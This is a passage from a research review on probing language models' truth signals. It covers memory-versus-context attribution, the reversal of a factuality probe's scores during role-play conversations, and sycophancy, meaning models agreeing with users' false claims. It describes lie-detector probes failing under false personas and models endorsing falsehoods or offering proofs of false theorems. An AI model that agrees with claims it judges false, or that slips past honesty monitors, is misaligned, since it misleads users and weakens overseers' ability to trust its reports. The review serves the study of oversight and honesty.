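The source score alone doesn't show whether a copied answer came from an accurate entry or a forgery, and the truth score alone doesn't separate the forgery from the lie, since the model's memory contradicts the answer in both. Together, the two scores separate the first four cases. When the truth score is low, an operator could check the document if the source verdict is "context" and investigate the model if it is "memory".

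We can only guess how these source probes would classify the lie, because they have learned only two categories, and a false answer that the model makes up on request is neither recalled nor copied. A probe that relies partly on whether the answer appears in the prompt would probably classify the lie as memory, because "Sydney" isn't there.

The false answer in the last case gets the same pair of scores as the true answer in the first, so the scores can't reveal an error when memory and context agree on a falsehood. Using the two scores together also requires a truth probe that follows memory, because one that followed context would miss the forgery in the second case.

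### When memory and context agree

The source score is also hard to verify when memory and context agree. In the first case, the model would give the same answer whether it took "Canberra" from the entry, from memory, or from both. To get around this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, take a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, replace it in the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. They count the original claim as coming from context if the answer changes to match, and from memory if it stays the same.

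By this measure, 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the claims from memory had citations about as often as the others, so a citation didn't indicate that the model had used the passage.

The best method tested for detecting such claims without editing the document was to compare the model's predictions with and without the passages, at the position of the disputed value. Its average AUROC was 0.79, but it mostly detected what the model knew. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, yet followed the edited passage in 191 of them. Among these 220 claims, the detector's AUROC was only 0.651.

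Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found a similar problem with methods that score each part of a prompt by its contribution to the answer. They trained models on one set of cybersecurity documents and then gave them passages from both that set and an unseen one. Four methods told the two kinds of passage apart at about chance, with a best result of 0.52. These methods mostly work by removing text and measuring the effect, but removing a passage doesn't remove what the model learned from it in training. As with Computational Reality Monitoring, though, the labels record whether the model was trained on a passage, not which source it used to answer.

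Neither study tested probes on activations, which may hold information that predictions and removal tests miss. To test this directly, researchers could give the model documents that agree with its memory and label each answer by whether it changes when they edit the document. They could then fit a source probe to activations from the unedited runs, where both sources support the same answer.

Even these labels are imperfect, because an edit creates a conflict that was not in the original prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims attributed to memory was 4.6% when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The model's memory and the original passages were the same each time, so the label partly reflects how believable the edit was. In about a quarter of the records for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the answer fit neither label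 because it included both the edited value and the one from memory, with a note that the source seemed to be wrong.

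## How the truth signal shifts during conversation and role play

A conversation contains the model's earlier replies as well as the user's claims, and those replies can commit the model to a position or a character. Lampinen and colleagues found that, as such a conversation went on, a factuality probe's scores reversed for answers about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for unrelated facts.

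### Balanced questions and the margin score

The main experiments used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. They checked the results by hand. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

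For each question, they placed "Yes" and then "No" in the model's reply and recorded the residual stream at that word each time, so the probe could score both answers regardless of which one the model would have chosen. They fitted logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing.

If φ(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, *a*⁺ is the factual answer and *a*⁻ is the non-factual one, then

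margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)],

where the sum runs over all the questions. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a later turn changes the scores to −1 and 0.5, it adds −1.5, because the probe now ranks the false answer higher.

Balancing the questions keeps a probe's preference for one word from looking like knowledge. If a probe gave every "Yes" a score of 1 and every "No" a score of −1, each question whose answer is yes would add 2 and each whose answer is no would subtract 2, so the margin would be zero. A negative margin doesn't mean that every question reversed, because a few questions with large changes can outweigh the rest.

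### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first fitted a probe on questions with no earlier conversation. They then put a short script before the held-out questions, in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted reply plays along by denying that it is opposite day. In two further exchanges, its scripted answers place the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica and make the Earth larger than the sun.

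The instruction alone made the probe much worse at separating factual from non-factual answers, and the two examples reversed its ranking. The ranking of a probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Both results also appeared, with more noise, in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned which answer the model treats as the right one to give. This is normally the factual answer, because post-training encourages factual answers. The model probably hasn't come to represent the Earth as larger than the sun.

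They therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still labelled by the facts. As with Jayabahu's mixed probe, a probe that follows the expected answer no longer fits the labels. But the new data don't include examples where the model has spent several turns playing a character, so a probe could fit them perfectly and still follow the character's claims.

### Generic facts hold while the topic reverses

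Lampinen and colleagues tested the new probe on two conversations. One, which Shanahan and Singler had published earlier, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers replayed the scripts as though it had.

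In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same and the margin for questions about the topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
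| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The figures for consciousness depend on the researchers' labels, which are contested because nobody has settled whether language models have conscious experiences. The 36.4% measures only how often the model agreed with those labels, and someone who held the opposite view would see the same reversal as an improvement.

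The chakra conversation is the cleaner test because claims about spiritual energy, or about a language model being a god, are much less open to dispute. After the conversation, Gemma answered every chakra question wrongly, whereas guessing would have got about half right. Its answers about its own identity also got worse, which makes sense if it was playing a god.

The stability of the generic facts is harder to interpret. Accuracy on them started higher (99.0% against 77.8% for chakras), so they may have stayed stable because they were more familiar to Gemma rather than because they were unrelated to the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues also chose the probe's layer partly by its accuracy on generic questions after the same conversations, which favours layers where those facts stay stable. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the reversal, though, because the pattern was similar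 in all the later layers.

### Replays, arguments and stories

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the replayed scripts caused the reversal by having Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation, keeping the user's side as close to the script as they could. The topic margin reversed in much the same way. The effect therefore doesn't require the model to have written the claims itself.

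In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) planted "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a different question about chess. Across 22 open models, the planted word shifted the next answer, and removing a single direction from the activations left at most 17% of the effect. Most of these questions ask for opinions or classifications, so the experiment measures commitment to an earlier answer rather than a change in the truth signal.

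Lampinen and colleagues also replayed a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. In another test, they added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. The user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the scripted response criticises those replies. The topic margin recovered substantially but stayed below zero. The generic margin unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of the generic questions correctly.

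Stories changed the margin far less than the conversations had. The margin hardly changed when Gemma's scripted reply was a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it changed somewhat more when the story was about a conscious language model named Gemma.

The reversal also depended on model size. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma showed little reliable change, perhaps because it makes less use of a long conversation. Qwen3 could not provide a second test of the consciousness conversation because it got only 52.2% of those questions right even with no conversation beforehand.

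The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues was no more robust. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly. After a conversation, these probes often scored below chance even on generic questions, and usually scored at or below chance on questions about the conversation's topic.

### Steering with the opposite effect

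If the meaning of a direction depends on the conversation, adding that direction to the activations could have different effects at different turns. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a direction fitted to the activations just before the answer, where it predicted whether the correct answer was yes. With no earlier conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer yes. After the chakra conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer no to the chakra questions. The effect on the consciousness questions was about the same before and after.

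The experiment shows that an intervention tested on short prompts can backfire later in a conversation. It doesn't show that the factuality probe's direction controls the model's answers, because the direction used here comes from a different token than the one behind the margin scores. In a related result, Armstrong found that changing only the system prompt (the instructions before a conversation) reversed how attention heads in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model used the earlier answer.

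### Three explanations

There are at least three ways to explain the reversal in the topic margin:

- **A changed view**: the model treats the conversation as evidence and now represents its claims as true.
- **A role**: the model represents what is true for the character it is playing, without giving up its ordinary view.
- **A probe out of range**: long conversations differ so much from the training prompts that the probe's score no longer measures factuality.

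They lead to different predictions:

| Test | Changed view | Role | Probe out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sides argue in turn | the signal moves towards the more convincing side | the signal switches with the speaker | no particular pattern |
| The model criticises its earlier claims | recovery if the criticism is convincing | recovery as the role changes | no reason to expect recovery |
| Unrelated facts | little change | little change, unless the character would deny them | probably fail as well |
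| A probe fitted on other role play | still follows the new view | may find the ordinary answer | may find the ordinary answer |

A sudden reversal can happen even when the model's view changes gradually. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the examples in a prompt as evidence that updates a model's belief, and finds that behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate. If a claim's log-odds start at −4 and each turn adds the same amount of evidence, raising them by 1, the claim's probability is 12% after two turns, 50% after four and 88% after six.

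The two-sided argument is harder to explain this way. Each side's earlier arguments stay in the prompt, so if the model weighed them all, its truth signal should shift less as the debate goes on. Instead, the signal swings whenever the speaker changes. The model could be giving far too much weight to the latest speaker, but Lampinen and colleagues think role play is the better explanation, and the swings support that view.

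Live and replayed conversations gave similar results, which also fits role play. But this isn't evidence against a changed view, because the claims were much the same in both. The stories don't separate the two explanations either, since a model that updated on evidence would also give little weight to science fiction. A better comparison would be an article that sincerely makes the same claims about chakras and gives the model no role to play.

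*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers independent support for the role explanation. It measures how close a model is to its usual assistant persona along an axis defined by the difference between average activations in that persona and in other roles. Three models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message predicted the next reply's position on the axis well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (0.10). A position that depends mostly on the latest message could easily swing back and forth in an argument. But the axis measures persona, so these results can't show whether the truth signal moves with it.

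The margin for generic facts stays stable, so a long conversation doesn't break the probe on every subject, but questions about the conversation's topic could still fall outside its range. The role and range explanations can both be right, since a probe may follow the role because its training data never separated the role's claims from the model's ordinary answers.

### Testing probes on false personas

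von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, provide some of the missing evidence on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. They kept questions that the model answered correctly as an assistant and falsely in character.

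A probe could separate these answers just by detecting which system prompt came before them. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the persona's prompt. On Gemma, a probe fitted to simple true and false statements in chat format then had an AUROC of 0.668. The AUROC of another established probe, fitted to instructions to be honest or untruthful, fell from 0.982 to 0.201.

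Von Klinski and colleagues traced part of the problem to compliance with instructions. In one test, the prompt required an answer in square brackets, and the two possible answers for the sum of 7 and 6 were "(13)" and "[11]". The simple-statement probe almost always scored the false answer in the correct format higher than the true one (AUROC 0.035). The researchers then added training examples in which the system prompt required the wrong answer, such as "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The new probe reached an AUROC of 0.988 on the compliance test and 0.900 on the personas.

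The ordinary answer was therefore still readable while Gemma was playing a false persona, which is evidence against a complete change of view. However, the result varied across personas, and the AUROC was only 0.693 for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books.

Lampinen and colleagues had also trained their probe on reversed answers, yet it failed on the chakra conversation. This might be because the persona tests had a single turn or because their probe read a different token. It may also matter that the model's own replies in the chakra conversation made false claims about the topic, whereas the persona prompts didn't state the false claims. A probe that followed context could therefore pass the persona test and fail the chakra one. But simple agreement with the context wouldn't explain the two-sided argument, because both sides' claims were in the prompt throughout. Running the new probe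 on the chakra conversation would be a direct test.

### What a deeper change looks like

If a model has really changed its view, it should defend the new claim and reason from it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested this by having models, mainly the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, play historical characters. It compared falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the view among Darwin's contemporaries that an aether carries light, with falsehoods the character would have rejected.

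A system prompt made Llama adopt the character's identity every time. False claims the character would have believed scored slightly higher than other falsehoods, but the probe still placed them with false statements. Fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1.

The paper then put these claims in the model's reply and challenged them by saying that many experts disagreed. The fine-tuned model defended 14.2% of the character's false beliefs, compared with 64.9% of statements that were true and accepted in the character's time. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character, so playing the character didn't make it defend everything the character believed.

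Training can have deeper effects. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. This training raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of false claims across all the topics tested. A more intensive form of character training raised scores by 0.124 and led the model to defend 62.3% of the character's false beliefs. Unlike a conversation, these methods change the weights, but the results suggest that Lampinen and colleagues' reversal would be stronger evidence of a changed view if Gemma also defended the chakra claims when challenged and used them in later reasoning.

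### Changes in stated views and actions

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied changes in what models say and do. They asked a model for its position, had it debate, read or do research, and then asked again. They also gave it tasks in which its choice of tool implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant would count as support for veganism.

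Debate and persuasion used moral dilemmas and safety questions, with up to ten rounds of persuasion by another model. Reading and research used political questions, with reading materials of up to 80,000 words. The table shows the percentage of stated views and actions that changed in two of the models, which newer versions have since replaced:

| Activity | GPT-5, views | GPT-5, actions | Claude 4 Sonnet, views | Claude 4 Sonnet, actions |
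|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion with information | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

The models' stated views changed early in the persuasion conversations, while their actions kept changing over more rounds. This makes it less likely that the models were only agreeing politely with their opponents. But the debate instructions assigned each model a side to defend, so a later answer or action could be a continuation of that role. The models had no assigned side when reading, so the smaller effects of reading are better evidence that context alone can change a model's position.

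Geng and colleagues tested which parts of the reading mattered by hiding the sentences most relevant to each political question. Reading the full conservative texts changed 90% of Grok 4's views, and 83% to 90% still changed with up to 200 relevant sentences hidden. The researchers conclude that the broader framing matters more than specific information. But the relevant sentences alone also changed 77% to 90% of the model's views, so either part of the text may have been enough to change them.

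None of this shows what happened to a truth signal, because moral and political questions have no agreed correct answers, and Geng and colleagues left internal representations to later work. A model may also change its answer without losing the old one. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) traced wrong multiple-choice answers to a few attention heads that copy whichever option they attend to. Persuasive text redirected those heads to the wrong option, and restoring their original outputs made the correct answer more likely again.

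## Sycophancy: does the model believe the user or only agree?

Suppose a user says they believe Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks if they are right. If the model says yes, but answers Canberra when asked neutrally, it is showing factual sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject. We can't tell from the reply alone whether the model's judgement has changed or only its answer. Studies of models' internals have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they compare different things.

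### Three accounts of the same answer

A sycophantic model may represent the user's claim as false but agree anyway (the override account), a view Pandey (2026) defends in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. It may instead treat the claim as evidence and give it too much weight, so that its judgement changes along with its answer (the updating account). Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is a failure of the same process that lets models accept useful corrections. Or the model may miss the error (the missed-error account), either because it hasn't learned the right answer or because it doesn't check the claim against what it has learned.

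The table shows how three idealised probes would score "The capital of Australia is Sydney" after the model has agreed with the user:

| Account | Probe that follows memory | Probe that follows context | Probe that follows the model's current judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | false | true | false |
| Updating | false | true | true |
| Missed error: the model knows Canberra but doesn't check | unclear | true | true or unclear |
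| Missed error: the model misremembers Sydney | true | true | true |

The user's claim doesn't change the model's weights, so a probe that read stored memory would mark Sydney as false under both override and updating. A probe that followed the context would mark Sydney as true in every row, so neither probe could distinguish override from updating. Distinguishing them would require a probe that tracks what the model judges true after taking the claim into account, and it is unclear whether any existing truth probe does this.

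### Heads that respond to wrong claims

Pandey studied twelve open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two kinds of prompt built from trivia questions. In one, a user proposes an answer and asks if it is correct. In the other, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false. For each attention head, Pandey averaged its output to the residual stream separately after wrong answers and after right ones, then measured the length of the difference between the two averages. A large difference means the head's output depends strongly on whether the answer is right.

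The heads that responded most were largely the same for both kinds of prompt. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 for user claims were also in the top 15 for plain statements, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. When Pandey replaced the true/false task in Gemma with one that didn't involve judging correctness, the overlap fell to 5 of 15.

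Silencing the 13 shared heads raised Gemma's rate of agreement with wrong claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on plain statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge, and that a sycophantic model detects the error in the claim it agrees with.

The figures for the unaltered model don't establish this. Gemma misjudged 31% of plain statements and agreed with 28% of wrong claims, so it may have agreed mainly where it didn't know the answer. After silencing, ignorance can't fully explain the agreement. Gemma was 70% accurate on plain statements, so if half of them were true, it still rejected at least 40% of the false ones. Yet it agreed with 81% of false claims. If the two sets of questions are equally hard, it agreed with at least 21% of the false claims despite being able to reject them as plain statements. But Pandey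 had switched off the heads that are supposed to register the error, so this doesn't show that an unaltered model registers it while agreeing.

The effect also varied between models. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, silencing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points instead of raising it. In two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to backup pathways in large models. Removing the direction that separates wrong from right user claims had a clearer effect at that size, raising agreement in Llama 3.3 by 27 points.

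### A probe fitted on user claims

Pandey also fitted a probe to tell wrong user claims from right ones and tested it on plain true and false statements. The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered. The AUROC was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.84 for Mistral-7B and 0.85 for Qwen3-8B, but only 0.61 for the smallest Qwen model. Pandey suggests that a usable monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.9 with few false alarms.

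This transfer is evidence that models process a user's claim and a plain statement in related ways. But the probe's training data included both wrong claims the model accepted and wrong claims it rejected. Gemma rejected most of them, so its probe could have learned the error signal from the rejected claims. The 0.83 therefore doesn't show that the signal is present when Gemma agrees with a wrong claim.

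The Qwen3-8B result is more relevant because that model agreed with every wrong claim in a separate test. If it did the same on the probe's training data, the signal must have been present when it agreed. However, its accuracy on plain statements was 50%, about what guessing would give, so its agreement may reflect a tendency to say yes to almost everything rather than deference to the user.

Training can change how often a model agrees without removing the signal. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with 39% of wrong claims, while Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same pretraining but newer post-training, agreed with 3.5%. The overlap between the two sets of heads changed much less, from 57 to 51 of 72. Pandey then trained Mistral-7B to correct mistaken users, including examples with right claims so that it wouldn't learn to disagree with everyone. Agreement with wrong claims fell from 28% to 2%, while the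 probe's AUROC on plain statements hardly changed, from 0.844 to 0.836. A model that agrees less often may therefore be making better use of a signal it already had, as the override account would predict. But training could also have produced this result by teaching the model to give users' claims less weight.

### Does the right answer ever take the lead?

If a model reaches the right answer and then overrides it, the right answer might be visible partway through the network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for it while models answered multiple-choice questions. They added a sentence in which the user claims to believe a particular wrong option. Seven models of around 7 billion parameters chose that option 63.7% of the time on average. This figure includes questions that the models would have got wrong without the added sentence.

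At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they translated the activations into scores for the four options, then rescaled them so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 1. Scores of 2, 5, 3 and 1, for example, would become 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0. Without the user's opinion, the right option's score rose above the others at around layers 16 to 19. With the opinion, the user's option became dominant at about layer 19.

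Wang and colleagues describe this as the user's opinion overriding learned knowledge. But they also report that the model never developed a strong preference for the right option when the opinion was in the prompt. So, on average, it did not settle on the right answer and later abandon it. This result fits the updating and missed-error accounts at least as well as it fits the override account.

This evidence doesn't rule out override, because the curves are averages and could hide some questions on which the right option took the lead. The method also detects only preferences between answer letters. A signal that the user is wrong could lie along a different direction, where a probe would find it.

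Wang and colleagues also changed the answer by swapping activations between prompts with and without the opinion. In Llama, they did this at layer 32, the last layer, so the swap mostly replaced a finished answer and provides little evidence of how the model reached it.

Pandey compared runs in which a model agreed with a wrong claim to runs in which it resisted. In the small Gemma and in Mistral, the gap between the two groups in how much they favoured the right answer peaked before the final layer, which Pandey interprets as early detection followed by a late override. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed no such peak. But even in the smaller models, an early gap means that the runs ending in agreement already favoured the right answer less than the others did. We would also expect this if the model had noticed the error only in the runs where it resisted.

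### Factual probes on answers the model changed

Ying and colleagues defined sycophancy by changes in the model's answers. They asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then repeated each question after a biography of an expert user who stated an answer. If the user named a different option and the model switched to it, they labelled the new answer a sycophantic lie. They labelled the answer honest if the user named the model's original option and the model repeated it. The model gave the user's answer in both cases, so the label depended only on whether that answer matched its earlier one.

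Probes fitted on plain factual statements could barely separate changed answers from unchanged ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe fitted on the sycophancy data itself scored above 0.95, so the activations do carry this information, but the factual probes don't detect it.

The same probes also scored about 0.55 on what Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lying. In this test, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The prompt calls for false statements, so they labelled true ones as lies. With these labels, a probe that followed the facts or the model's memory would have an AUROC near 0, and one that followed what the prompt called for would have an AUROC near 1. A score of 0.55 suggests that the probes follow neither consistently. They may give both some weight, so that the two roughly cancel.

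Ying and colleagues fitted one probe on all the data types together and take its success as evidence for a general truth direction. But this probe has to rank true statements above false ones after ordinary prompts and below them after the dishonest prompt. It can't be tracking only the world or the model's memory, so it must also use information about what the prompt calls for. Such a probe might be good at detecting answers that break expectations and still be a poor guide to what the model takes to be true.

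Factual probes transferred better to sycophancy in base models, which have had no post-training, than in chat models. In a comparison with slightly different probe settings, they reached an AUROC of 0.74 in base models, against 0.62 in the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood. Post-training may instead make a model more willing to accept what an expert user says. The model would then believe its changed answers, and a probe that tracked its beliefs would be right not to flag them. In two Qwen models, the gap between base and chat versions appeared only when the fitting procedure penalised large weights more heavily.

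### Why the two studies disagree

Pandey's probe compares wrong user claims with right ones, while Ying and colleagues compare changed answers with unchanged ones. The earlier formula for a probe influenced by memory, context and the model's coming answer,

score = *aM* + *bC* + *eA*,

shows why this matters. *M*, *C* and *A* are +1 if memory, context and the model's answer support the user's claim, and −1 if they contradict it. In the simplest version of each comparison, the values are:

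| Case | *M* | *C* | *A* | Score with *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.2, *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey: wrong claim, model rejects it | −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Pandey: right claim, model accepts it | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.0 |
| Ying: changed answer | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0.2 |
| Ying: unchanged answer | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.0 |

The gap between the cases is 1.6 in Pandey's comparison and 0.8 in Ying's. In general, the gap is 2*a* + 2*e* in Pandey's and 2*a* in Ying's, where the 2*e* term is absent because the model accepts the user's answer in both cases. A probe that mostly detected whether the model was about to say yes or no would do well on Pandey's data and badly on Ying's.

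Some of Pandey's other results suggest that the probe detects more than the answer the model is about to give. The Qwen3-8B probe worked even though that model apparently said yes to everything. Pandey also tested agreement about matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the same heads were involved, but the direction separating agreement from disagreement was almost at right angles to the one for factual errors. If the factual direction had only tracked whether the model was about to agree, the two directions should have been more similar.

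The studies also cover claims of different difficulty. In Ying's study, Llama switched to the expert's answer in only 8.5% of cases, and it switched less often when it had been confident or correct. The changed answers therefore come disproportionately from questions on which the model's memory was weak. Pandey's data include all the wrong claims, many of which are easy to reject.

Pandey offers a different explanation: probes fitted to the whole residual stream pick up details of one task, while difference-of-means directions capture what the tasks share. This is hard to assess because the paper describes the probe behind the 0.83 figure as difference-of-means in one place and logistic regression in another.

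### The user as one source among several

Shapira and colleagues tested how much sycophancy depends on the claim coming from the user. They took multiple-choice questions that two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) had answered correctly, and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option. They attributed the sentence to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

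The user's opinion influenced the models more than a friend's did, but much less than a claim from a credible source. Models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a professor supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the professor. The updating account predicts all of this, since stronger evidence should have more influence.

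Wang and colleagues found no such sensitivity in their smaller, older models. Whether users claimed to be beginners or experts changed each model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points, and the activations for different levels of expertise largely overlapped. Stating the same opinion in the first person rather than the third had a larger effect, raising agreement by 13.6 points on average. If claimed expertise had no effect on those models' agreement, that agreement was not a sensible response to evidence. The two results don't directly conflict, because Wang and colleagues varied what users said about themselves, whereas Shapira and colleagues used outside sources.

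To test whether models were seeking approval, Shapira and colleagues varied who would see the answer. In one version the user would see it and could reply, while in the other only a private grader would see it. They told the models in both versions that only factual correctness counted. The user's false claim shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in each version. Separate checks showed that the models could identify who would see their answers and use this information when points depended on it.

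This is good evidence that the models were not agreeing strategically to please an observer. It is weaker evidence against override, because post-training could have produced a habit of agreement that persists without an audience. Following a professor also doesn't show that a model has changed its mind, since it could override its own view for a professor as easily as for a user.

### Why less sycophancy can mean fewer corrections

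In a further test, half of the questions were ones that the model had first answered wrongly, and the added claim gave the right answer. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the suggested answer across all the questions:

| Model | Suggested by the user | Suggested by a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 seems to be less responsive to suggestions in general, rather than better at telling good evidence from bad. It ignored most suggestions from credible sources, including correct ones, and in both models the credible source was about 1.3 times as persuasive as the user. Opus 5 would look much better than the other model on a test that measured only agreement with users. Instructions to resist users' opinions also made models less responsive to credible sources.

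Shapira and colleagues then looked for shared machinery in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 sycophantic answers from each model and estimated how removing each weight *w* would affect them. If ℓ is the loss, which is high when the model finds an answer unlikely, then setting *w* to zero changes the loss by roughly

−*w* · ∂ℓ/∂*w*.

For a weight of 0.2 and a slope of −3, the estimate is +0.6, so removing the weight should make the sycophantic answer less likely. Out of billions of weights, they protected those that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring others to zero.

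On new questions, the rate at which Llama gave in to users fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Most general abilities changed little. But useful corrections became weaker too, although the researchers had not used any examples of them to choose the weights. This table shows how far a claim moved the model towards the asserted answer, in log-odds:

| Claim | Llama, before / after | Qwen, before / after |
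|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 / 3.63 | 16.37 / 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 / 2.86 | 24.86 / 18.72 |

Llama lost 53% of its response to the useful corrections and only 35% of its response to users' errors. Qwen had a better trade-off, losing 25% of its response to the corrections and 42% of its response to the errors.

When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched those selected for sycophancy. Repeating it with new sycophancy examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all. These shared weights might revise the model's judgement, or they might simply copy an asserted answer into the reply. The overlap would support the claim that a sycophantic model has changed its mind only if they revise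 its judgement.

### False theorems the model doesn't catch

For a hard problem, a model may have no stored answer to compare with the user's claim. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) altered 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions so that each asked for a proof of something false. For example, one problem originally asked for a proof that a polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asked for a proof that all its roots are real.

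GPT-5 did best of the eleven models but still offered a proof of the false statement 28.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. These 2025 models are much weaker at mathematics than current ones, so newer models would probably do better.

Most models made this mistake more often when they couldn't solve the original problem. GPT-5 accepted the false version of 20.8% of the proof problems it could solve and 47.2% of those it couldn't. This fits the missed-error account, because a model that can't work out the right result is unlikely to notice that the user's version is wrong. But not knowing how to solve the problem can't explain the 20.8%. In some cases the model may just not check the user's version. Telling DeepSeek to validate the problem before solving it roughly halved its rate of accepting false versions.

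Petrov and colleagues considered whether a model might sincerely believe the false statement. They asked the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to prove the true opposite of each false statement, and it tried 97.7% of the time. They take this as clear evidence of sycophancy. A firm belief in the false statements is unlikely, since the model attempts whichever proof the prompt requests. But a model with no view would do the same, so the test doesn't show that Qwen3 knew which statements were false.

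A related experiment suggests that models can accept a false claim even when it doesn't appear to come from the user. Petrov and colleagues made the false theorem look like the model's own earlier suggestion and then asked for a proof. The strongest models did about as well as before, but the weaker ones accepted false theorems up to 15.6 percentage points more often.

### Is the answer without context the model's real belief?

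Researchers can call a changed answer a lie only if they assume the model still believes its earlier answer. That assumption is reasonable for a fact like Australia's capital, which a model recalls with near certainty, but much less reasonable for a hard science question.

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 55%, option D 25%, and B and C 10% each. An expert who is right 80% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, then says the answer is D. To update, we multiply each option's probability by the chance that the expert would say "D" if that option were correct:

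| Option | Before | Chance that the expert says "D" | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.067 | 0.037 | 15% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.007 | 3% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.007 | 3% |
| D | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 80% |

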